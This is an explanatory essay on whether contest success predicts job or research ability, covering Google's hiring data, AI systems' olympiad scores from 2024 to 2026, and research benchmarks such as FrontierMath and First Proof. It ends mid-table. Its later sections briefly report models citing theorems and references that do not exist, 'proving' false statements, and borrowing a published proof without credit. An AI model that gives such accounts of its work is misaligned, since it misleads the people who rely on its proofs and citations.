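The best-known claim about contest programmers at work is that they perform worse on the job. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, made it while answering questions after a lecture in Vienna, according to the blog post *being good at programming competitions* (2015). Google had applied machine learning to its hiring data, and Norvig was surprised to learn that winning a programming contest was "actually a negative factor for performing well on the job". He suggested that contest winners were used to solving problems fast, while the job rewarded people who reflected more and made sure things were right.

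The data were weaker than the remark implied. Bartholomew Furrow, in *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, says that a Google team built the model in the mid-2000s to find out which features of employees predicted good performance. Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's own contest, Code Jam, says the relevant feature was taking part in contests, not winning them. Someone who had won a major international contest got the same label as someone who had lost a regional one. The model also had many overlapping features, so the score for any one of them was hard to interpret. (Furrow adds that senior engineers criticised the study until the company dropped it, but says this part is hearsay.)

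Norvig later withdrew the claim. A commenter on Codeforces quotes him as saying that "after gathering more data, the correlation went away". He concluded that anyone who collects data on many rare events will find some accidental correlations and can then make up stories to explain them. If a team tests 100 features unrelated to performance at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance.

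### How hiring can create a negative correlation

Even a large, accurate dataset could have shown contest programmers doing worse at Google, because it would include only people Google had hired. Suppose contest skill and job skill are unrelated among applicants, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100. A company that hires everyone whose two scores add up to at least 150 will hire one applicant in eight.

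An applicant with a contest skill of 100 needs a job skill of at least 50, so hires with that contest skill have an average job skill of 75. An applicant with a contest skill of 60 needs a job skill of at least 90, so those hires average 95. In general, hires with contest skill *x* have job skills from 150 − *x* to 100, with an average of 125 − *x*/2. Each extra point of contest skill therefore goes with half a point less job skill on average. This slope of −0.5 equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The hiring rule treats both skills alike, so the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is also −0.5.

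In this example, contests didn't make anyone a worse engineer. But a manager who looked only at her own staff would see that the best contest programmers were the weakest employees, and might wrongly start rejecting people for having won contests. Her mistake was in hiring, where she gave contest skill as much weight as job skill. Her hires average about 83 for job skill, whereas the top eighth of applicants by job skill alone would average about 94.

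Employers can't observe job skill directly, though, so they need clues, and contest skill may be one. The simulations in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job* start from a slight positive correlation between contest skill and job skill in the whole population. Among a company's employees, the correlation stays positive, at almost 0.2, if the company hires perfectly, but becomes negative if it gives contests too much weight. The post concludes that an employer should give some weight to any measure that correlates positively with what it wants, but not too much.

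Furrow thinks Google gave contests too much weight in the early 2000s. He had a physics degree, no experience and a good finish in Code Jam, and he got an internship there after one phone interview. If he is right, contest results could still correlate positively with job performance among Google's applicants, even though Norvig eventually reported no correlation among its employees.

Selection also makes one result from the IMO studies more convincing. Low scorers who still earned doctorates probably had other advantages, such as persistence or a good supervisor. The link between scores and research should therefore be weaker among people with doctorates, yet *Talent matters* found that it was hardly weaker.

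For software, there is no comparable study that follows contestants whether or not they were hired, and much of the remaining evidence is personal testimony. In the discussion that Arpa started, a 2014 ICPC world champion describes more than six years as a database developer at VK, a Russian social network. The most useful algorithm in his work there was binary search, which a beginner can learn in an afternoon. He thinks contest programmers soon lose habits such as one-letter variable names, and that they find maintainable code hard to write for the same reason every new engineer does. He considers arrogance a bigger problem, since a champion may not listen to colleagues who know more about other parts of the job. He also doubts that "good software engineer" describes a single skill, because a large project needs both people who build rough prototypes quickly and people who maintain software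 for years.

### Chen on what contests are for

All these studies treat research or employment as the outcome that matters. Chen, who compared olympiads and research to ping-pong and tennis, objects to judging olympiads that way. He says they were never meant to produce researchers. He thinks the confusion arises because people have come to use "math" to mean research. "Math contests should be relevant to math" sounds obvious, but in this usage it means "Olympiads should be relevant to research", which needs an argument.

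He thinks contests are worth having for other reasons, because they give teenagers interesting problems, friends with similar interests and practice at working hard on something they may fail at. He also says that the problem-solving ability they build is useful elsewhere in life. He quotes Richard Rusczyk, a well-known teacher of contest mathematics, who would be "very disappointed" if all his students became mathematicians, because other fields also need people who can solve hard problems. On this view, the olympiad can still have succeeded for a contestant who became a surgeon, even though she has zero publications in Agarwal and Gaule's data.

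Chen's argument is about how to value contests and doesn't change the correlations. In notes added after readers replied, he also concedes that it can help to tell some students that olympiads are different from research. Some parents may see poor contest results as a reason for their child not to study mathematics, but a correlation of 0.28 among IMO contestants is weak evidence for that conclusion.

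### Why the correlations may not hold for AI

A teenager who trains for 20 hours a week for five years practices for about 5,200 hours, enough for only perhaps five thousand problems at an hour each. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 contest-programming system, trained on tens of thousands of problems and millions of solutions, as Scott Aaronson notes in *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. It also generated about a million candidate programs for each new problem and discarded nearly all of them.

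Suppose that a contest score is the sum of general ability, which also helps with research, and practice at contest problems, which doesn't, and that the two vary independently. To use invented numbers, ability might have a standard deviation of 10 points among people, and practice one of 5. The correlation between score and ability is then 10/√(10² + 5²), or about 0.89. Among AI models, practice might have a standard deviation of 30, because some developers train heavily on contest problems and others hardly at all. If the standard deviation of ability is still 10, the correlation falls to 10/√(10² + 30²), or about 0.32. Evidence about people therefore can't settle whether contest scores rank models correctly for other work, but researchers can check by testing the same models on both. Agarwal and Gaule had the same worry on a smaller scale when they asked whether some countries' contestants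 had simply trained more.

New problems guard against memorised solutions but not against the effects of heavy practice, because a new contest problem may closely resemble hundreds that a model has practised on. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate generative AI, warns that when training and test examples come from the same distribution, many of them will be very similar.

People also share a biology, so an employer can assume that an IMO medallist has many abilities the contest never tested. For example, she can remember what a colleague told her the day before and learn an unfamiliar codebase over several months. Everyone can do these things to some extent, and her medal is evidence of how she differs from other people. A model with the same score may lack some of these abilities, so someone has to test for each one.

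The human studies also measure what contestants achieved after years of further education. Of the IMO contestants who earned mathematics doctorates, 90% did so within 13 years of their last olympiad, and people with that training produced most of the research that Agarwal and Gaule counted. A contest score at seventeen loosely predicted how much a person would gain from those years, but someone who reads a model's contest score usually wants to know what the model can do now.

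## What did AI systems' contest medals show?

AI systems went from a silver-medal score at the IMO in 2024 to claims of full marks in 2026. The evidence these scores give about ability depends on which problems the systems solved, how they solved them and who marked the answers.

### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The silver-medal score came from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that did only mathematics. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that a proof assistant can check, and left geometry to a separate program called AlphaGeometry 2. Together they solved four of the six problems, though AlphaProof had several days and contestants had nine hours. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, reviewed their solutions before the next year's contest. AlphaProof's most impressive success was problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. The problem asks for a proof that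 every function with a certain property also has a second property. People solve it by building up general facts about such functions. AlphaProof applied the given property over and over, which amounted to a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. The two unsolved problems were both in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangement, and neither seems to have a brute-force solution.

Language models still wrote poor proofs in early 2025, although they did well on contests such as AIME that ask only for an answer. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier tests. In one, models' proofs for the 2025 US olympiad (USAMO) had serious flaws, and in the other, no model got more than 5% of a large set of IMO shortlist problems right. For the corpus itself, 13 judges with olympiad experience marked more than 5,000 proofs by newer models. On questions with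 a final answer, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its accuracy when the judges also required a correct proof, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8%. Two models with the same AIME score could therefore differ a lot in how often they could justify their answers.

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), writing their proofs in ordinary language. Each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the IMO certified Google's score, while former IMO medallists, rather than the IMO, graded OpenAI's proofs.

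The programming results that year were at least as strong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) notes that an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, which would have put it first. The fourth-placed human team, the last to receive gold, solved nine. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system outscored all but five of the 330 contestants. An earlier OpenAI system had narrowly missed bronze the year before.

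### Full marks in 2026

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to return solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions. Only seven of the 666 contestants got full marks. Richard Chen's *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in a family of three.

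Deedy Das, an investor, reported that four other models also scored 42. But *Premieră mondială* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, says that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded those solutions. NVIDIA also entered a system, which got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) says that official IMO graders marked all six proofs.

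At the 2026 IOI, another NVIDIA system scored more than any contestant. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) say in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they ran it before the problems became public, under the contestants' time, submission and internet restrictions. They call the run unofficial and unsupervised. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), developers later reported that their agents, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, earned full marks at both olympiads. For the IMO, they used versions of the problems translated into a formal language. In July, OpenAI entered an exhibition match against the finalists of AtCoder, a Japanese contest that it sponsored. Its system solved all five algorithmic problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers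 at a world coding competition* (2026).

| 2026 contest | System | Score | Who marked or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO | Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | 42/42 | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu |
| IMO | Huawei, Celia | 42/42 | IMO organisers, according to press reports |
| IMO | NVIDIA, Nemotron system | 30/42 | IMO graders, according to NVIDIA |
| IMO | Four models tested by Das | 42/42 each | Claude-based agents |
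| IMO, formalised | GPT-5.6 Sol with Humanize agents | 6/6 | The agents' developers |
| IOI | NVIDIA, Nemotron system | 535.4/600 (best human 498.27) | NVIDIA, unsupervised |
| IOI | GPT-5.6 Sol with Humanize agents | 600/600 | The agents' developers |
| AtCoder finals | OpenAI system | 5/5 | Exhibition match at the contest |

Who grades the answers matters more in proof contests than in programming contests, where hidden tests determine the score. NVIDIA used language models to grade its system's proofs during the IMO, and a separate panel of models graded them again afterwards. Both estimated about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave, and the whole excess came from the two problems the system had failed to solve. An error of that size would turn a score of 40 into a perfect 42, so a 42 from AI graders is weaker evidence than a 42 from official IMO graders.

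The colour of a medal adds little information to the score, because the cutoff for gold depends on how human contestants did that year. The cutoff changes with how well the problems suit them, even if AI systems' ability stays the same. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems in 2024 and missed gold by one point. NVIDIA's system also solved four in 2026, and two points of partial credit brought its score to 30, one above the cutoff. The same score would have missed gold by five points in 2025.

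### Five easier problems and a brutal one

The 2025 gold medals caused the most excitement, but Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that most of it was misplaced. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and came up with the ping-pong analogy. On his scale, a 30 is medium-hard, a 40 is hard and a 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Chen's rating | Subject | What it takes, according to Epoch AI | What the two models did |
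|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | One insight | Solved it with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | A long grind | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Doing the obvious thing | Took the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Working through cases | Took the usual human route |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Doing the obvious thing | Took the usual human route |
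| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Did not find the right answer |

Problem 3 gives an example of "the obvious thing". It concerns functions *f* for which *f*(*a*) divides *b*^*a* − *f*(*b*)^*f*(*a*) for all positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. Since this holds for every pair, a contestant naturally tries special ones. Setting both numbers equal to *n* shows that *f*(*n*) divides *n*^*n* − *f*(*n*)^*f*(*n*). Since *f*(*n*) also divides *f*(*n*)^*f*(*n*), it must divide *n*^*n*. Trying prime numbers next gives much of the rest of the solution.

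Problem 6 has no such starting point. Contestants must find the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but one square in every row and every column of a 2025 by 2025 grid. The answer is 2112, though the natural guess is 4048, and contestants must also prove that no smaller number works.

Because the problems' difficulty ratings jumped from 25 to 50, a system that could solve nothing above 25 and one that could solve everything up to 45 would both have scored 35. The models had already passed the lower mark in May, when Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30. The contest also couldn't show whether they had caught up with AlphaProof, which solved a problem rated 40 by brute force in 2024. This mix of problems was unusual, since only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems in that period received a 50.

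This is a good argument about level, but the result surprised Epoch AI more than the title of its analysis suggests. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, and only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or produce something creative. Two models then solved problem 3. It is reasonable to explain this by saying that problem 3 turned out to be easier than usual, but five solutions were still more than Epoch AI had considered likely.

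The ratings also measure difficulty for people. When the MathArena group gave the same problems to publicly available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3, rated 25, in one of four tries. Each try involved choosing the best of 32 candidate proofs. No public model solved problem 1, which Chen had rated easiest, at 5. Because these models found problem 1 harder than problem 3, even a contest with evenly spaced ratings wouldn't have shown clearly where their ability falls on a human scale.

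### Problem 1 by eye and by algebra

The points (*a*, *b*) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* at most *n* + 1, where *n* is at least 3, form a triangle with *n* points along each side. A set of *n* different lines must cover all of these points. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the contestant has to find how many of the *n* lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever *n* is.

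The insight is that when *n* is 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's outline has 3*n* − 3 points. A line that doesn't run along a side meets the outline at most twice, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* of those points, which is less than 3*n* − 3 when *n* is at least 4. The line along the side isn't sunny, so removing it and the points on it leaves a smaller triangle with *n* − 1 points on each side, and *n* − 1 lines, of which the same number are sunny as before. Repeating this step reduces the problem to three lines and six points, which a contestant can check by hand.

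Anyone who draws the triangle can see that removing one edge leaves a smaller triangle of the same shape. Chen makes this reduction in one sentence. A solver can also do it algebraically, by changing coordinates. Suppose the removed line is *x* = 1. The remaining points have *a* ≥ 2, *b* ≥ 1 and *a* + *b* ≤ *n* + 1. Substituting *a*′ = *a* − 1 gives *a*′ ≥ 1, *b* ≥ 1 and *a*′ + *b* ≤ *n*, which are the original conditions with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. The same shift turns a line *px* + *qy* = *r* into *px*′ + *qy* = *r* − *p*, which has the same direction, so sunny lines stay sunny. If the removed line is *y* = 1, the same substitution works for *b*. If it is *x* + *y* = *n* + 1, the remaining points already satisfy *a* + *b* ≤ *n*.

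Both arguments are complete, so a grader has to give them equal marks. The proofs from Google and OpenAI used paragraphs of algebra for this step. Epoch AI suspects that the models lack spatial intuition and needed extra thinking time to compensate. This is a guess based on the written proofs, and a person who saw the answer in a picture might also write out the algebra to satisfy a strict grader. But the guess is consistent with every public model failing a problem that people find easy. Seven points on problem 1 probably show that a human contestant can reason about shapes, but they may show only that a model can manipulate inequalities.

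### Five proofs without a gap

The 2025 result was better evidence about reliability. Each company could submit only one solution per problem, and none of the five proofs from either model had a logical gap. If a system has probability *r* of writing a flawless proof of a problem like these, its chance of getting all five right is *r*⁵, which is 33% when *r* is 0.8 and 77% when *r* is 0.95. If *r* were 0.8 for both companies' systems, the chance that both would get all five right would be only 11%.

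That 11% would be too low if other companies tried, failed and kept quiet. With ten companies at *r* = 0.8, three successes would be about average. Still, the result was a large improvement on the flawed USAMO proofs of a few months before, and the models had no automatic way to check whether a proof in ordinary language was valid. An OpenAI researcher also claimed that the company's model detected that it didn't have the right answer to problem 6. If so, it had a skill that many models in *BrokenMath* lacked when they "proved" false statements.

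The public models of that summer were much less dependable. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (Frieder and Hart, 2025) tested 16 of them on that problem, with one attempt each, and all 16 failed. A full solution had been online since at least 2017. The task is to prove that if *x* and *y* are operations that can be combined and undone, and *xy*² = *y*³*x* and *yx*² = *x*³*y*, then neither operation does anything.

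A short proof starts from the first equation, *xy*²*x*⁻¹ = *y*³. Using it repeatedly gives *x*²*y*⁴*x*⁻² = *y*⁹, *x*²*y*⁸*x*⁻² = *y*¹⁸ and *x*³*y*⁸*x*⁻³ = *y*²⁷. By the second equation, *x*³ = *yx*²*y*⁻¹, so *x*³*y*⁸*x*⁻³ also equals *y* · *y*¹⁸ · *y*⁻¹, which is *y*¹⁸. Hence *y*²⁷ = *y*¹⁸, and *y*⁹ is the identity. Then *x*²*y*⁴*x*⁻² is the identity too, and so is *y*⁴. Since *y*⁹ and *y*⁴ are both the identity, *y* is as well. The second equation now reduces to *x*² = *x*³, so *x* is also the identity.

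Frieder and Hart conclude that six problems are too few to judge a model's reasoning. Their own evidence is a single problem, chosen because models fail on it, and they did not have access to the experimental systems that won gold. They also expected newer models to solve the problem soon. Their test does show that a user in August 2025 couldn't assume the models on sale were as reliable as the medal-winning systems.

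### Problems written for schoolchildren

In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* (2026), Beckett Bradford, a high-school student in New York who also takes university classes, argues that AI systems' ability to solve contest problems is both notable and useful. Bradford is replying to people who dismiss all these results because contest problems need only techniques that teenagers know, while a language model has read much of the mathematical literature. Solutions to many old problems are hard to find, so students who are stuck ask a model instead of searching. Bradford once invented a problem and solved it in about forty minutes, and GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes.

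The objection is right that a model may know things the setters didn't expect. One 2025 USAMO problem was related to Gabriel graphs, a topic outside the syllabus, and models recognised the connection in their attempts. This didn't help them enough to solve the problem, but on another problem such knowledge might replace the idea the setters wanted to test. Someone has to read the solution to find out whether it did. However, the contestants' age is a poor guide to difficulty, because some professional mathematicians find a problem 3 or 6 very hard.

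Bradford's examples support the modest claim that solving contest problems is useful to people who work on them. The examples come from one student's experience, and he doesn't generalize them to research. He thinks the best AI is probably better than any individual at olympiad problems, but calls this "a narrow piece of olympiad math". In his experience, models that solve problems well are still poor at writing good new ones, whereas many former contestants go on to set problems and run contests.

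He also describes how contestants' access to these systems affected a take-home test that could lead to a place on Canada's IMO team. For the first time in the test's history, students needed a perfect score to advance, and the organisers discontinued it over concerns about cheating. He says results at supervised contests have hardly changed.

### What is left to measure

The strongest systems are close to saturating the IMO. A perfect score still gives a lower limit on what a system can do on problems of this type, and the same exam can separate weaker systems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the 2026 problems, with 7 points for a complete proof and 0 for anything less. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem. None of the eighteen runs with models below the frontier solved problem 3, which NVIDIA's system had also failed to solve.

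Contest scores can also show how much of a result comes from the harness, the software that runs the model. In the same test, GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points with its developer's own coding agent and 32.0 with AutoFyn, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0. On the 2025 IOI problems, NVIDIA's larger general model scored 304 with one program per problem. It scored 502, above the gold cutoff of 438.3, when it submitted ten programs in each of five rounds, using the scores from each round to guide the next. It chose each ten from up to 200 candidate programs. Human contestants may also submit 50 times, but they don't write that many candidates. A user who calls the model once per problem should expect a score closer to 304.

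The amount of computation also varies widely. NVIDIA's IMO system began each problem with 384 attempted proofs, and its own models judged each one 16 times. The full run took about 4,800 hours of GPU time, though the system had found all six submitted proofs after 1,464. Moshkov and colleagues then let it continue past the deadline. More than eight hours into the search, it produced a better attempt at problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially scored 4 out of 7. The extra computation did not improve its attempt at problem 3. A score at the deadline would not have shown this difference between the two problems.

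Harder problems can restore some of the lost range, though perhaps not for long. At the AtCoder finals, OpenAI's system needed about three hours for one problem and solved another only near the end. A member of its team said the system could not have solved most of the five problems six months earlier. AtCoder's other division has no maximum score, because contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended task. OpenAI came second there in 2025, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, and first in 2026. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its 2026 score.

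## How did contest-winning systems do on research-level problems with known answers?

Research-level problems with known answers are guaranteed to be solvable, like contest problems, but they need specialist mathematics and usually longer arguments. If contest-winning systems do badly on them, the reason must be the knowledge or length required, not the lack of a guarantee that a solution exists. The effect of these two demands looked enormous in 2025 but had shrunk a great deal by the autumn of 2026, although some of the change came from repairs to the tests.

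### FrontierMath and its answer key

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

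Models don't have to prove their answers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (words or parts of words), before it submits a small program that returns its answer, often an integer. As in AIME, a model therefore gets full credit for a correct answer even if it only extrapolated from a pattern in small cases. One contributor to the benchmark, commenting on the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, says the problems vary greatly in how easy their answers are to guess.

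In July 2025, when Tier 4 was new, the best score was 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that OpenAI's o4-mini achieved this score and that most other leading models scored zero. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, but only four were the same both times. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% by early 2026. Garre, Knutsen and colleagues (2026), in *RIEMANN-BENCH*, cite a May score of 48% for Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of AI agents. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems then in the set. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the model later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that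 Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The test changed during this climb. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept running out. In June 2026 it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, so 19 of the original 50 had been faulty. If even a model with the right mathematics could never have scored on those 19, the highest possible score would have been 31 out of 50, or 62%, and the co-mathematician's 48% would have been about three-quarters of the maximum. That assumption is extreme, since a model can sometimes work out what a badly worded problem was meant to ask. But the rise from 48% to 97.6% almost certainly overstates how much AI systems improved in four months.

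Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that the corrections raised the models' scores but left their order broadly the same. Scores from the faulty version are therefore fairly reliable for ranking models, but they understate how well the models did.

GPT-5.2 Pro's results on FrontierMath Tier 4 show no sign that the model benefited from OpenAI's access to some of the solutions. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved five of those 28, compared with ten of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

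### Strong on FrontierMath, weak on school problems

At first, models had done better on FrontierMath than their contest ability suggested. In early 2025, before Tier 4 existed, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when it could use Python. A larger OpenAI model, o3, had already scored 25%, and Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had expected it to "crush the IMO". In the essay on over-updating, a former IMO silver medallist explains why this was too optimistic. The medallist gave o3-mini problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian school competition, and judged it about as good as the country's best eighth-grader. As far as the medallist knew, it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem.

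In one KöMaL problem, pupils had to decide whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and makes a jump of each positive whole-number length exactly once. It can. Suppose the grasshopper is at *p*, and let *m* be the smallest number it hasn't visited and *d* the smallest length it hasn't used. It jumps far out to *N*, moves on by *d*, jumps much further out to *M* and then returns to *m*. If *N* and *M* are large enough, every landing place and every length is new. Starting from 1, for example, it might visit 10, 11, 100 and 2, with jumps of 9, 1, 89 and 98. Repeating these four steps with the new *p*, *m* and *d* eventually covers every number and every length. Five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved the problem, but o3-mini got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time the medallist asked.

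OpenAI and the medallist had used the model differently, which explains some of the discrepancy. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let it reason for far longer than ordinary users could, and Epoch AI's own test of o3-mini gave 11% rather than 32%. The medallist thought the answer format mattered more. While helping to choose problems for contests with numerical answers, the medallist had found it surprisingly hard to put creative problems into that form. In AIME, the main idea is usually familiar to anyone who has practised enough, and the hard part is calculating correctly. Whichever explanation matters more, the same model solved problems that take specialists hours and failed one that 14-year-olds could solve, so how hard people found a problem was a poor guide to whether the model could solve it.

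### Riemann-Bench with and without a time limit

By April 2026 the gap had reversed. Garre and his co-authors at Surge AI, which sells training data and practice environments for AI models, built Riemann-Bench from 25 problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. The contributors, who included professors and IMO medallists with doctorates, had often needed weeks to solve them. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was included. Every problem has one exact answer, so a program can mark it.

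Seven leading models averaged between 2% and 6% over 100 runs per problem, although the same models or close variants had near-perfect scores on AIME. Garre and colleagues say this drop "illustrates the qualitative difference between competition mathematics and research-level problems".

In one documented failure, a model had to count certain algebraic structures built from Hahn series, which are infinite series whose exponents can be any real numbers. An expert estimated that the problem would take 40 to 50 hours. The structures break up into a few simple kinds of pieces, so a solver can count the combinations that satisfy the conditions. The model instead applied an unrelated theory, cited a theorem and a reference that don't exist, and answered 2²⁹⁹, which was wrong by orders of magnitude.

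Surge AI later ran the models again and got very different results. The newer scores below are from its *Riemann-bench* leaderboard as of October 2026.

| Model | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3% | 8.0% |

Surge AI explains the difference in a note at the end of *How we designed Riemann-bench*. The first runs stopped after an hour, while the later ones had no time limit and took place when the models were performing more stably. Yet the paper had claimed that its set-up ruled out "implementation bottlenecks" as a cause of low scores. The ranking also changed. GPT-5.2 went from joint last to first, and the Spearman coefficient between the two sets of scores is only 0.18.

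Newer models scored higher still, led by GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 72%. (All the newer scores are multiples of 0.8%, which is consistent with five runs on each of 25 problems. If so, the top two differ by three runs out of 125.) The best score rose 68.4 points in about six months, with 31.6 points coming from rerunning the old models and 36.8 from newer models.

This is hard to reconcile with a qualitative difference, if that means contest-strong models lacked a kind of ability that research-level problems require. More time would not have supplied a missing ability, yet GPT-5.2 succeeded on 37.6% of its attempts once it had enough time. That rate is still far below a near-perfect AIME score, so a difference of degree remains. The speed of the later improvement is weaker evidence, because developers may have trained newer models on research-level problems. In that case, the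 models could have acquired a separate skill rather than extended the one they used in contests.

### Proofs in front of referees

FrontierMath and Riemann-Bench both require an exact answer, which excludes most research mathematics. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues' *RealMath* (2025) used software to search 14,747 theorems from research papers for statements with a single exact answer, and found 407, or fewer than 3%. The achievement in the rest is usually the proof, which somebody has to read to assess.

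*IMProofBench* (2025) was an early test of research-level proofs, in which the mathematician who wrote each problem graded the solutions. GPT-5 gave complete solutions to 22% of the problems, two months after the experimental systems won gold at the IMO.

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, goes further by using results that its contributors have proved but not yet published. In February 2026, the organisers posted a first batch of ten lemmas and gave everyone a week to prove them. The Sociable reports that public models confidently produced proofs of all ten, but experts accepted two. AI companies did better with their internal models, but nobody could check how much people had helped. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, although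 the rules forbade mathematical prodding.

The organisers therefore ran the second batch themselves. They chose ten problems with known proofs of at most eight pages (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Contributors first tried their problems on several strong models for up to 30 minutes each, and none solved any of the ten. Four systems then had a single 24-hour session without human help. Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had at least two referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had errors so easy to fix that a referee wouldn't need to see the correction.

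ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, produced passing solutions to six problems. It produced nothing for a seventh because of errors on OpenAI's servers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) puts its score at "six or seven" because some solutions were on the borderline of passing. The server errors are another reason to give that range, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the seventh problem on its own. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and a harness from UCLA each solved five problems. Princeton's harness, which used Gemini and had technical faults, solved one. Between them, the systems solved seven problems.

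These scores are lower than they would be for typical lemmas, because the organisers used preliminary tests to discard problems that models could reduce to published results. But the eight-page limit also excluded longer proofs, which are common in research.

The time people had needed to prove a result was again a poor guide to whether the systems could prove it. Two systems gave flawless proofs of a result about lattices that had taken its authors four or five months. No system proved a result in metric geometry that Larry Guth had found in about two weeks of part-time work as a postdoctoral researcher. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt quoted a theorem practically identical to the one it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem. More generally, referees found that solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest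 ones.

How close a problem was to published work seems to have mattered more than how hard it was. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide, settling a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he posed a variant to which his theorem did not directly apply. Three systems solved it by translating his proof, in places line by line, and none credited him for what they had borrowed. But ProofCouncil solved a problem about random equations by a route that the problem's authors hadn't used, and it proved a slightly stronger result. All three referees rated that proof essentially flawless.

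In another problem, solvers had to decide whether to prove or refute the claim that a certain kind of space can always be shrunk continuously to a point. The mathematicians who posed it had spent two or three hours trying to prove a related property before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately. All four systems also found a counterexample. On two other problems, however, Princeton's system tried to prove a false statement.

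### Contest and research scores side by side

The table below pairs contest and research-level results from about the same time, except in the Claude rows. Those rows pair results from the same model, because Claude's research-level scores come from Surge AI's October list. Its contest scores come from LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.7 on AIME 2026* and MindStudio's *Claude Opus 5 benchmarks explained*, neither of which reports an official contest entry.

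| Date | Contest result | Research-level result | Same system? |
|---|---|---|---|
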